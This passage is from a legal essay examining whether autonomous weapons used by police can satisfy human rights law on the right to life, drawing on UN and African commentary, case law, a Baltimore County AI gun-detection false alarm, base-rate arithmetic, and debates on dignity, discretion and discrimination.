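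The ban was also easier to accept politically because governments do not need autonomous weapons against demonstrators to defend their countries. In the 2018 debate, Yadh Ben Achour had pointed to a contradiction between the rules on warfare, which let states improve their defences, and human rights law, which urges them to limit new weapons. Shany's doubts about a general ban likewise rested on a comparison with soldiers in battle. He attended the 2019 meeting and spoke on several other paragraphs, but the record contains no objection from him to this one.

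A government would have a weak argument if it claimed that the Committee, by banning lethal autonomous weapons at assemblies, accepted them everywhere else. Paragraph 65 still applies elsewhere, and it starts from the position that states should not use them. There is a stronger argument that the ban should extend to all policing, but it depends on the reason for the ban. If the reason is that nobody can answer for a machine's mistake, it applies as much to a single suspect as to a crowd. The danger to bystanders and the fear that such weapons could deter people from joining a protest are better reasons for limiting the ban to assemblies.

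### How much weight the two paragraphs carry

In 2014, while the Committee was drafting a general comment on the right to liberty, some governments stressed that general comments do not bind them, according to the CCPR Centre's *Draft General Comment on Article 9*. The Committee replied by citing the International Court of Justice's judgment in the *Diallo* case, and said that its comments played an important role in case law and in the formation of customary law.

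That case concerned Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo, then called Zaire, had detained and expelled. In 2010 the Court held that his detention and expulsion had violated the Covenant, and noted that the Committee's case law supported its reading. The Court said it did not have to follow the Committee's interpretations but should give them "great weight", because states had set up this independent body specifically to supervise the treaty and because international law should be clear and consistent.

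The Court showed the limits of this deference in 2021, in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*. Qatar complained that the Emirates had discriminated against its citizens, in breach of the convention against racial discrimination. The committee that monitors the convention had said that it could cover unequal treatment based on citizenship. The Court considered that view but, applying the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, concluded that "national origin" in the convention does not include current nationality. It therefore had no jurisdiction to hear Qatar's claim. Under these two judgments, a monitoring body's opinion carries considerable weight but cannot replace an argument from the treaty's text.

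Paragraph 65 has weaker support than the interpretations that persuaded the Court in *Diallo*, which rested on decades of cases. The Committee had no cases on autonomous weapons in 2018, and several members said that it knew little about them. When it adopted the comment, Photini Pazartzis described the text as a balance between codifying existing practice and developing the law. A court would have good reason to see the burden of proof in paragraph 65 as a development of the law and to treat it as a recommendation. The requirements of necessity and proportionality that the state must prove are much more firmly established. Paragraph 95 has a similar weakness, although the detailed rules on firearms in crowds support it.

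The Committee could strengthen both paragraphs by applying them, but it does not appear to have mentioned autonomous weapons since 2020 in a decision on a complaint or in a review of a state's record. The lack of decisions is unsurprising, because complaints usually come from people a state has already harmed, and police are not yet known to use these weapons against people. In its reviews, however, the Committee regularly questions states about their laws and equipment, so it could ask a government that is developing autonomous weapons how it has established that their use would comply with article 6. The answers would help to show what kind of proof is enough.

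### The African Commission's test

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, addressed the subject three years before the Committee. The Commission said in paragraph 35 of its General Comment 3, on the right to life (2015), that states should consider using new weapons technologies in hostilities only if they strengthen protection of the right to life of the people affected. It added that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control.

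The African Commission requires meaningful human control, while paragraph 65 is concerned with results. If a police force could prove that its autonomous drone shot fewer people by mistake than its officers did, it could use that record as evidence under paragraph 65, although the record might not be sufficient. The record would not help under the African text if no person had meaningful control over the drone's choice of target. The African Commission's comment is no more binding than the Committee's, but most African states are parties to both treaties, and a state that wanted to follow both bodies would need to keep human control as well as prove the weapon's results.

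The African paragraph's sentence on machine autonomy contains no words limiting it to war, although a government could object that the paragraph begins with hostilities and so concerns only war. It would also be strange to require human control over a machine that kills enemy fighters but not over one that kills suspects, whom the law protects more strictly.

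## Whether a machine can judge that force is necessary

Some critics think that no police force could ever provide the proof that paragraph 65 of General Comment 36 asks for, because the rules on force call for a kind of judgment that machines lack. Christof Heyns made this argument as UN special rapporteur and later as a scholar. Human Rights Watch made it in 2014 and again in 2025. It has four steps:

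1. Force is lawful only if it rests on a judgment that it is necessary against this person at this moment.
2. That judgment depends on the person's intentions, the context and the alternatives to force.
3. Machines cannot make such a judgment.
4. Force that a machine applies on its own is therefore arbitrary.

In his 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns said that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the circumstances of each case before using force, including the "subjective intention" of the person they are facing. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems (AWS)* (2016), he concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement, because police decisions to use force require more personal involvement than decisions in battle.

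Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) supplied most of the detail for the argument that a machine cannot judge whether force is necessary. It argues that necessity, proportionality and last resort all require someone to assess the specific situation, and that nobody can program a robot in advance for every situation it may meet. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report repeats the argument and extends it to systems that learn from data, since no training data will cover every situation either.

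### A judgment about one person

The Committee and the European Court have both condemned killing people because of the category they fall into. The Committee's case concerned police in Bogotá who shot seven people because they were suspects, and the Court's concerned Bulgarian regulations that let officers shoot any fugitive soldier who did not stop. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* describes a "duty to individuate the use of force" under human rights law. It is less clear whether a human has to make the judgment about each individual.

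*Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British campaign organisation Article 36, uses the term "target profile" for the set of conditions under which an autonomous weapon will apply force. A profile can be crude, such as any human shape inside a fence. A weapon with that profile would, like the Bulgarian regulations, allow force whether or not the person posed a threat. A profile can also be narrow, such as a person aiming a rifle at another person. The system would check that condition separately for each individual, using what its sensors detect at that moment.

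Police already use conditional orders of this kind. A commander may tell a marksman to fire if the suspect raises his gun towards a hostage. The marksman applies a condition that someone else set, and few people would call the shot arbitrary for that reason. However, he can hold his fire if he sees that the suspect is raising the gun to hand it over. The first step of the argument therefore rules out crude profiles, but it rules out narrow ones only if the machine cannot detect what the profile leaves out.

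### Intentions, context and alternatives

Human Rights Watch accepted in 2014 that a machine, like an officer, can take account of visible signs such as a weapon. It doubted that a machine could interpret tone of voice, facial expression and body language, whose meaning varies with the situation. An officer can read these partly because she is human too. A suspect may also behave differently in front of a robot. He may not know how to surrender to it, and his fear may look like aggression.

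These cues matter a great deal in some cases. A person holding a gun over a man on the ground may have attacked him or may have just disarmed him. The cues hardly matter when someone is walking through a school shooting children, because the police can tell that he is an imminent threat without interpreting his expression. Officers who have two seconds to decide also rely mostly on what is visible. How much judgment the law requires therefore varies from case to case, which weakens any argument that covers all cases.

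The point about alternatives is stronger. Police normally use force to arrest someone, and Heyns noted in 2014 that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anybody. A drone can broadcast a warning and fire, but it cannot physically restrain anyone, so sending it alone removes most of the milder options before the encounter begins. A state that sends a drone where it could have sent a team with shields has made a planning decision that it must answer for under *McCann*.

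### Fear, error and progress

One reply from defenders of autonomous weapons is that a machine has no life to protect. An officer who shoots a man holding a knife is often defending herself, but the law does not allow killing a person to save a drone, so a machine should be able to wait where she could not. This reply draws support from Heyns's argument that technology which gives a state more control over force also gives it a heavier duty to use that control.

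Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack the human reluctance to kill. An autocrat could use them to fire on his own people when soldiers might refuse. That is a serious reason to keep such weapons from abusive governments, but a weaker reason to keep them from a careful police force that writes a strict profile.

The larger problem with the reply is that a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage. Its operator is not in danger either, and can wait just as long. Autonomy adds speed and the ability to work when the radio link fails. Those benefits matter only when somebody else's life is at risk and that person would die if the robot waited for a human decision.

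Another reply is that human officers make terrible mistakes, as the deaths of Jean Charles de Menezes and the two Bulgarian conscripts show. Human Rights Watch concedes that people violate these rights, "sometimes egregiously", but says that they can also respect them and understand the consequences of violating them. This does not really answer the reply, which is about how often innocent people die. If a machine reliably killed fewer of them, its opponents would need another objection, such as the one Heyns raised in a passage on statistics in the 2014 report. He warned against a "crude utilitarian approach" that automatically prefers whatever protects the most lives overall.

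The comparison between human officers and machines is hypothetical for now, because there is no record of autonomous policing. Their errors would also differ in kind. An officer's bad judgment affects the people she meets, but a flaw in a program is present in every copy, and a correction would reach every copy too.

The last reply is that the technology is improving. In 2014, and again in 2025, Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff by talking. AI systems can now hold fluent spoken conversations and describe what is happening in a video. Calming an armed man in a street is a different task from answering a user's questions, but it no longer seems safe to say that a machine will never do it.

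Some opponents of autonomous weapons admit that their case depends on what machines can do. Akkuş (2022) concludes in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States* that these weapons cannot meet a state's duties under the right to life. Yet he concedes that a machine would satisfy the duty to choose proportionate weapons if it distinguished permissible targets as a human would, for example by shooting a terrorist about to detonate a bomb and harming nobody else. Human Rights Watch would still object to such a machine because it thinks that delegating the decision violates human dignity.

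The claim that machines cannot judge that force is necessary has to be tested with evidence about a particular system in a particular place. A model that interprets most scenes correctly may still make too many mistakes for a task in which almost everyone it watches is harmless.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting with friends after football practice. According to The Baltimore Banner, he finished a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

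The school used Omnilert, a program that searches security camera footage for objects that look like guns. Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* gives the timeline from the school district's records. The software flagged a possible gun at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled the alert by 7:06. The principal reported it at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23.

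Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the complaint's allegations that the software flagged a Doritos bag as a gun with 90% confidence, and that Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without noticing the mistake. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes a further allegation that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". No court has ruled on these allegations.

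Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The software mistook a crisp bag for a gun, an error that an officer standing next to Allen would have been unlikely to make. But people made the later mistakes, including the principal who passed on a cancelled alert. A weapon that acted on the first alert would also have left no time for the human checks that prevented the worst outcome. The safety staff took two minutes to see that there was no gun, and the officers who arrived looked before deciding whether to fire.

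The company and the district said that the system had worked as designed and blamed poor lighting for the error. That defence is reasonable for a tool that relies on people to catch its mistakes, but it would not excuse a weapon that fires without human review.

One incident cannot show how often the software is wrong, but even rare errors would add up at the scale on which it operates. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the district had connected it to more than 7,000 cameras in 165 schools. If each camera produced one false alarm a year, staff would handle about 19 a day. The 90% figure is also easy to misread, because a confidence score usually measures how closely an image resembles what the software has learned to label a gun. The chance that the object is a gun also depends on how often guns appear on camera.

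### Why the setting matters as much as the accuracy

Suppose police use a system to scan 100,000 people entering a festival, two of whom are attackers. It detects 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. On average it flags 1.98 attackers (2 × 0.99) and about 100 innocent people (99,998 × 0.001). If a weapon fired at everyone the system flagged, about 98% of the people it targeted would be innocent.

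If the same system is used in a building with 300 people, one of whom is a gunman, it flags on average 0.99 gunmen (1 × 0.99) and about 0.3 innocent people (299 × 0.001). Innocent people make up about 23% of the expected flags, compared with 98% at the festival.

The system is equally accurate in both places, but one person in 300 is dangerous in the building and only one in 50,000 at the festival. This proportion is called the base rate. If the police wanted no more than 1% of flagged people to be innocent, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 30,000 in the building, and one in five million at the festival.

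A manufacturer's accuracy figure cannot establish that a weapon is safe to use, because the police also need to know how many attackers to expect among the people it will scan. The same weapon might be defensible in one place and indefensible in another. Its accuracy may also vary with conditions. A system that does well in a bright corridor may do much worse at dusk, or among people who are running and carrying phones. In an emergency, some of the innocent people in the building will be armed police officers, whom the system could mistake for attackers.

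Cameras also scan people repeatedly. If the system scanned everyone in the building ten times and its errors were independent, it would flag about three innocent people as well as the gunman, so three-quarters of those it flagged would be innocent. The true share would be lower because the errors would not be fully independent. An object that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

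A second check can greatly reduce the number of innocent people flagged if it is independent of the first. At the festival, another test with the same accuracy would cut the expected number from 100 to 0.1, and innocent people would make up about 5% of those who failed both tests. But reviewers who see only the image that misled the software may well make the same mistake, as Omnilert's reviewers allegedly did.

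The same arithmetic applies to police officers, so most people they suspect in a crowd are innocent too. But officers usually respond to suspicion by looking again or asking a question, so they can be wrong many times without injuring anyone. The same software could help them decide where to look.

Even if a machine correctly flags someone as a threat, that is not enough to justify shooting him. Someone with a gun in his bag at a festival gate may be planning a massacre, but if he has not reached for it and officers can still stop him, the threat is probably not yet imminent.

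### Whose belief counts when the software is wrong

The European Court of Human Rights' rule on mistaken killings depends on what the officer honestly believed, and software has no beliefs. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a phone for a gun, a state that wants to rely on this rule has to find a person who held the mistaken belief.

The people who program a weapon might be the ones who judge that force is necessary. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, argues that the real decision lies with those who determine what kinds of target a weapon will attack. He compares autonomous weapons with older ones such as the Mark 46 torpedo and the CAPTOR naval mine, and admits that nobody can know in advance every target such a weapon will engage. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on his work, questions whether programming a system beforehand is the same as deciding to kill in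 the moment.

Heller's answer is reasonable for war, where an enemy warship is a lawful target because of what it is, but it fails for policing. A programmer may hold the general belief that people who aim rifles at others are usually about to kill, but she cannot have believed anything about the man with the phone, because she has never heard of him.

The commander who switches the weapon on is a better candidate. He may know there is a gunman in the building and honestly believe the weapon will hit only the gunman. But he needs good reasons to believe the weapon works that well in that setting. If he activates it at the festival, he ought to know that nearly everyone it flags will be innocent. Even in the building, where 23% of the expected flags are on innocent people, he would be accepting a risk that no police force would knowingly accept from a marksman.

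A third possibility is that nobody held the relevant belief. A court would then have to judge the killing on the actual facts, and since the phone was not a gun, the force was unnecessary and the state violated the right to life. This would make the law stricter for machines than for officers, with good reason. The Court's leniency was meant for officers in dangerous moments, whereas officials who buy and deploy a weapon have months to consider its errors in safety. No court has ruled on the point, but this seems the best reading of *McCann*, where the Court excused the soldiers but not the state.

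Akkuş instead suggests classing a machine that decides on lethal force as a law enforcement official. But the Basic Principles require officers to be trained in police ethics and human rights, and assume that they can follow that training. Calling the machine an officer would assign it duties it cannot owe, and could draw attention away from the state, which has those duties.

The state's own responsibility under the Covenant does not depend on whether any person or company can be punished or sued. Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that a superior is liable only if he knew or should have known what was coming, which is hard to show when a machine's behaviour is difficult to predict. It also argued that US law often protects weapons makers from lawsuits.

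The last step of the argument from judgment also needs a qualification. Suppose the machine shoots a man who was about to kill a child, but could not have told him from a man rescuing her. The force was in fact necessary, and it is difficult to call the death arbitrary merely because the machine was right only by luck. The fault lies in sending a weapon that could not tell the two men apart. It is more accurate to conclude that a state breaches its duty to protect life when it deploys an autonomous weapon without good evidence that the weapon can make the necessary distinctions in that setting. In some settings, a state may have such evidence.

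### Gunmen and hostage-takers

The strongest case for an autonomous weapon is a gunman who is killing people when the police arrive. The threat is clear, there is no prospect of negotiation, and each second of delay may mean another death. A target profile based on firing a gun, not just holding one, would avoid mistaking crisp bags and phones for weapons. It would still match a guard who was shooting back, so the police would need to keep their own people out of the area or give the system a reliable way to recognise them.

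Police can use a robot to kill without making it autonomous, as they did in Dallas in July 2016. A gunman who had killed five officers took refuge in a college building, and negotiators talked to him for hours before the police sent in the robot that killed him. The police knew which man they were attacking, and somebody decided that he had to die then. The doubt under human rights law is about timing. The man was cornered, and the robot could have kept watch on him without risking an officer's life, but he was armed and had shown that he would kill. A court would have to ask whether the danger to others was still imminent, or whether the police could have waited longer. An autonomous weapon would not have made the killing easier to justify, because the police had plenty of time to decide.

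San Francisco's 2022 proposal was different because it set a rule in advance. According to Gomes Beirão and Wouters, it would have allowed remotely controlled robots to kill only in extreme circumstances that posed an immediate risk to life. A senior officer would still have had to decide whether each emergency met that standard. In an autonomous version, the software would apply the rule, and nobody could say that a particular emergency was not the kind the city had meant.

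It is harder for a machine to judge when force is necessary against a hostage-taker than against an active gunman. A man holding a pistol to a hostage's head poses an imminent threat, but he may not intend to fire, and talking to him is often the best chance of saving everyone. The difficult decision is when to stop talking, which an officer bases on the man's tone and demands and on what the negotiators have learned over several hours. A machine that fired as soon as the man matched its target profile would shoot in the first minute, before negotiation could work.

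Two European Court cases that Akkuş discusses also show that the choice of weapon matters in a siege. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, the authorities used an incapacitating gas to end the siege of a Moscow theatre. The Court accepted the gas as proportionate because it left the hostages a high chance of survival, but criticized the planning of the rescue, in which many of them died. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, where terrorists held hundreds of hostages in a school, the Court accepted that lethal force could be justified but held that the use of indiscriminate weapons, including tank cannon and flame-throwers, violated the right to life. A precise autonomous gun would be far less indiscriminate than a tank, so the objection in *Tagayeva* would not automatically apply to it. The state would still have to show that the gun could distinguish a captor from a hostage forced to stand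 at a window with a rifle.

A machine's fast reactions could save a hostage in the second when the captor turns his gun away. Police could use that speed by having an officer mark the captor as the target, authorise the shot and leave the machine to choose the moment. A person would still choose the target and judge that force was necessary.

### Crowds and Taser drones

The Committee has already ruled out lethal autonomous weapons at demonstrations, but the ban probably does not cover a football crowd or a Christmas market. The main objection there is the festival calculation. Human Rights Watch also notes that hoods, helmets, gas masks and mock weapons can make people in a crowd look more dangerous than they are. A person hitting someone may be defending himself from an attacker the camera did not record. An error rate measured on people walking through a gate would be a poor guide to errors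 in such a scene.

Police would be more tempted to use a drone that fires a Taser by itself than one that fires a lethal weapon, because its mistakes would usually not kill. Manufacturers have long been interested in such hardware. In 2014 Heyns described one drone that could fire an 80,000-volt dart at an intruder and another that could carry a Taser with a range of 100 feet. He also reported that a German company had developed systems that automatically release tear gas if someone ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area.

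The lower legal threshold for Tasers makes the machine's task harder, because a man about to throw a punch and a man who is slow to obey can look alike. Heyns warned that officials might not check whether the force exceeds what the case requires, because the weapon is labelled "less lethal". At the festival, a Taser drone would shock about 100 innocent people, some of them frail or standing on steps, to stop two attackers. Amnesty International (2014) therefore wanted any prohibition on autonomous weapons to include less-lethal ones, both in and outside armed conflict.

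The case for the drone is strongest when the alternative is a gun. Suppose a drone stuns the man with the kitchen knife as he charges at the officer. He would probably survive, where a bullet might have killed him, and the drone might react faster than she could. If tests in similar conditions showed that the software could distinguish a charge from a stumble, it would be hard to call that single use of force unnecessary. The police would still need somebody nearby to treat him. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reported that Heyns doubted even remotely controlled machines could do other parts of an officer's job, such as helping people in need. The police would also have to explain why an officer watching the drone's video could not have fired the Taser herself. They might have a good answer if she had only two seconds to act, but not if the man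 had been standing still for ten minutes.

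## Whether leaving the decision to a machine is unlawful in itself

Suppose tests show that a police drone assesses threats as well as the best officer on the force. It shoots a gunman who is about to kill a child, at the moment when that officer would have fired. The gunman cannot complain of a mistake, so if the shooting still wronged him, it must be because no person decided to kill him.

Heyns drew this distinction in his last report to the UN General Assembly, in 2016, which the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints. He wrote that the question of whether a weapon can aim lawfully mainly concerns bystanders, while the question of whether a machine should make the decision at all mainly concerns the person it aims at. Campaigners also have a tactical reason to argue about the decision itself, since better software may one day overcome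 an objection about mistakes. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions because it is less open to "technological fixes".

### Dignity

Human Rights Watch starts from the premise that every person has an inherent worth, which anyone who kills must take into account. A killing can therefore be wrong because of how the decision was made, even if the result is right. On this view, only a being that understands the value of a life can take it into account, and a machine does not have this understanding. The philosopher Peter Asaro says that humans have it because they are mortal and have experienced loss. Heyns said that a machine reduces the victim to the zeros and ones of computer code. A killing by a machine would therefore violate dignity, however accurate the machine is. Heyns added that the victim loses any chance, "futile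 or not", of appealing to the other side's humanity.

According to the Covenant's preamble, human rights derive from the inherent dignity of the person, and the Committee said in General Comment 36 that the right to life includes an entitlement to a life with dignity. Heyns inferred that a killing which violates dignity may also violate article 6, though in 2016 he wrote only that killing by a machine "may" be a violation in itself.

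The legal step is the weakest part of the argument, because lawyers do not agree on what dignity requires. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, noted that some writers treat dignity as a right and others as the foundation of all rights, and that people on both sides of the abortion and euthanasia debates invoke it. Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity. But she thought that other weapons do too, and that campaigners should not rely on the dignity argument alone.

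German law is more specific about what dignity requires, but it does not clearly help the gunman. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects. The Court did not think that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would violate their dignity, since they had created the danger and were responsible for it. The gunman is in the same position. However, the law it struck down left the order to a minister, so the Court did not have to consider decisions made by a machine.

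Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, objects to using "dignity" so broadly that it covers everything immoral. In his view, which Sharkey summarises, dignity belongs to individuals and not to the human species, and it protects a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. On this view, being killed by a machine is not in itself humiliating. He thinks autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians who live in constant dread of them, but remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. People living in a district permanently patrolled by armed police drones would have a serious complaint on this ground, whether a person or a machine decided to fire.

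Another reply to the dignity objection is that a bullet does not grasp the value of a life either. Opponents of autonomous weapons answer that the person who fired it could. But an officer who fires a split-second shot in terror probably gives no thought to the worth of the man in front of her, and courts do not treat her shot as a violation of his dignity for that reason. The objection must then require only that the killer be capable of valuing the victim, even if it did not do so at the time, which is a much weaker protection. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that if a weapon can switch modes, no outsider could tell whether it had violated the victim's dignity.

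Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks the objection should rest on machines' lack of consciousness, not on any inability to think. This makes the argument stronger now that AI systems can reason through unfamiliar problems. It is no easier for a court to apply, however, because nothing in the law on the use of force refers to the consciousness of whoever fires.

Some people at risk might also prefer the machine. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests weapons that kill at once might be better for dignity than imprecise ones that leave people to die slowly. An innocent person caught in a police operation would presumably choose whichever shooter was less likely to hit him. But this reply only works if the machine is more accurate than the officer. If they are equally accurate, even a modest concern about dignity would count against the machine.

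Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, makes the argument about outcomes most forcefully. He is responding to *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, which holds that replacing human decision-makers matters in itself. Heller thinks it is ethically wrong to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, and he cites research on how bias and fear distort human decisions in combat. His argument concerns war, and part of it does not apply to policing. He argues that the law of war suits machines because it mostly relies on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, and rarely on intentions. Police rules depend on how imminent a threat is and whether milder means would work, so an advantage for machines would be much harder to demonstrate. Heller also puts the burden of showing that advantage on the state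 that wants to use the weapon, a position close to paragraph 65 of General Comment 36.

### A decision about the individual

The argument from arbitrariness is meant to avoid the vagueness of dignity by relying on the words of article 6. The article bans arbitrary killing, and the Committee treats a lack of due process as one form of arbitrariness. Proponents argue that due process requires somebody to decide about this person, in these circumstances, and that every killing by an autonomous weapon is therefore arbitrary, because the weapon applies a rule that people fixed before they knew anything about him. Asaro drew that conclusion for war, and Heyns reported it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. In 2016 Heyns wrote in his own name that a killing may need "a deliberative human decision" to avoid being arbitrary.

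Heyns supported the claim by noting that people let machines judge whether a tennis ball was out but not whether a defendant is guilty, and that legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence. European data protection law also restricts some decisions based only on automated processing.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a police shooting is not a punishment and no hearing comes before it. A man who charges at an officer with a knife cannot question the rules before she fires. In the Bogotá case the Committee objected that the police had given the victims no chance to surrender or explain, and a machine could give that chance. A weapon with a narrow target profile also checks each person's conduct at the time. No human makes that check, but article 6 does not state that a human must.

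Paragraph 65 also counts against the argument. If every killing by an autonomous weapon were arbitrary, no state could establish that such a weapon conforms with article 6, and the Committee's words "unless it has been established" would have no purpose. Shany had also refused to call the weapons unlawful by definition.

There is a reasonable argument that the law already forbids these weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that the Covenant's drafters understood "arbitrary" to cover unjust killings as well as illegal ones. The word can therefore include a moral view that states come to share. The African Commission requires meaningful human control, and in 2020 the Committee banned lethal autonomous weapons at assemblies, with no exception for accurate ones. These two texts are signs of such a view, but they do not amount to general agreement among states.

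### Discretion

Law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti explain more precisely what a fixed rule leaves out. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), they draw on administrative law, the rules on how officials use their powers, because they find the usual arguments for and against these weapons unsatisfying. Lieblich presented the argument to the Geneva talks the same year, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

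Lieblich starts from the view that modern war is often a form of government. A powerful state that uses force against individuals in a weak or failing territory owes them duties, much as an administration does to the public. Officials who hold power over people must consider each case and may not bind their discretion in advance, though they may follow a policy. In *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, which Lieblich cites, the British courts allowed a ministry to refuse grants for cheap items as a general rule, provided that it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. An autonomous weapon cannot reconsider a rule in this way, because it lacks metacognition, the ability to examine its own reasoning and notice that a rule does not fit. The state has therefore bound its discretion before the encounter, and Lieblich concludes that the use of force is arbitrary even if the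 result is good.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. Considering someone's particular case shows respect for that person, and officials who never adjust their rules will make bad decisions in the long run because nobody can foresee everything.

Lieblich also considers several replies. One is that programmers exercise discretion when they write the software, but he answers that they do so at the wrong time. A commander who activates the weapon usually cannot predict what it will do, and a weapon he could predict exactly would probably be too simple to follow the law. Programming it to stop in complicated situations does not help, because recognising that a situation is complicated already takes discretion. A shooter cannot reconsider after firing a bullet either, but it lands so soon that circumstances rarely change. Landmines wait for a long time, which Lieblich counts against them.

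The argument is considerably stronger in policing than in war. Its most disputed premise is that a state at war is governing the people it attacks, but a police force is clearly part of the administration. Police also have more to decide than soldiers, who may attack enemy fighters because of their status. Lieblich gave the example of an armed rescue robot. A man who tries to destroy the robot while it is saving someone is in effect killing that person, so the robot might in theory be justified in shooting him. Lieblich said that in practice it takes significant discretion to be sure this is happening.

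However, two of Lieblich's concessions limit his conclusion. First, he accepts a short delay between a human decision and its effect. Suppose an officer sees a gunman in a corridor and switches on a weapon that may fire only in that corridor for the next 20 seconds. She has considered this case, and little is likely to change before the weapon fires. The argument is much stronger against a drone that patrols a district for a week. Second, he applies his conclusion only to machines that cannot exercise true discretion. In 2016 he could describe them as following fixed algorithms. AI systems can now reason about cases that nobody programmed them for and report that they are unsure. It is debatable whether that amounts to discretion, but the argument depends on what machines can do.

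Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that machines could obey the law better than soldiers. They argue that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. They cite George Orwell, who declined to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running along a trench holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon would have fired, since it uses force to the full extent that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky think that this freedom to hold back is part of human dignity, and that human rights law supports a requirement of human control better than the law of war does.

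Shany's argument is notable given the position he took in 2018, but it protects a freedom to hold back that is narrower in policing. Orwell's soldier was no immediate threat, so a police officer would have broken the law by shooting him. Human rights law already requires police to show much of the mercy that is optional for soldiers. Where it allows a fatal shot, the attacker is usually about to kill somebody, and the victim may die if an officer spares him. Heller similarly argues that in war, choosing not to kill when killing is lawful can do more harm than good. The freedom to hold back is more valuable when the official rules are unjust, as with the Bulgarian regulations on fugitive soldiers. An officer could have refused to fire under those regulations, but a machine programmed with them would not have refused.

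### Unequal error rates

A machine that performs as well as officers on average may still treat some people much worse than others. Under paragraph 61 of General Comment 36, a killing based on discrimination, in law or in fact, is arbitrary for that reason alone. A state cannot defend such a killing by showing that the weapon is accurate overall.

Commercial software has sometimes made far more errors on some groups of people than on others. Human Rights Watch cites an older study of three products that guessed people's gender from their faces. The error rate was never above 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was over 20% in one product and over 34% in the other two. Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a threat, so these figures do not predict how often a weapon would shoot the wrong person.

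Suppose police check 100,000 harmless people a year, 90,000 from a city's majority and 10,000 from a minority. Officers wrongly use force against 2 in every 10,000 people in each group. An autonomous system does so against 1 in 10,000 of the majority and 10 in 10,000 of the minority.

| | Majority (90,000) | Minority (10,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Autonomous system | 9 | 10 | 19 |

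The system makes slightly fewer mistakes than the officers, but it harms five times as many members of the minority. If its error rate for them were the same as for the majority, it would harm one of them instead of ten.

If the state has measured the rates and uses the weapon anyway, it has knowingly exposed one group to most of the danger, which weakens any defence that nobody intended this and that a technical flaw is not discrimination. If it has not measured them, it cannot establish under paragraph 65 that the weapon conforms with article 6. It may still be impossible to prove that a particular victim would have lived had he belonged to the majority. But software is easier to examine than the major's motives in the Bulgarian case, since testers can run the same scene repeatedly with people of different appearance.

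Equal error rates would not be enough either. A system that wrongly attacked 10 in 10,000 people in each group would treat the groups equally but be much worse than the officers. Even if the rates were low and equal, police could send the system mainly into minority districts. Human Rights Watch quotes the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who expects states to use autonomous weapons largely where people of colour and Muslim communities live.

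Disability is harder to test for, because it takes so many forms. Software may mistake a cane for a gun, and a deaf person may not hear a machine's warning. More data does not always help. Human Rights Watch describes a test in which a model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would go forwards. Additional data only increased the model's confidence in that prediction.

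### Personal data

Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that these weapons violate the right to privacy before they injure anyone. Developers need huge amounts of personal data to train and test them, and the weapons keep collecting it in use. Under the Covenant, a state may interfere with privacy only if doing so has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Privacy International thinks the current processing of data for these weapons meets none of these conditions. It notes that data protection laws often exempt national security and defence, and it rejects the assumption that more data makes a weapon more accurate. Human Rights Watch likewise considers the surveillance these weapons require to be arbitrary.

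The objection is strong against a weapon that looks for particular people or predicts who is dangerous, because either task requires watching a whole population. It is weaker against a system that only recognises someone firing a gun, because developers could train it largely on staged scenes with paid actors. Exemptions for defence also matter less for ordinary police work. Most of the surveillance would be just as intrusive without the weapon, as it is with the thousands of school cameras in Baltimore County.

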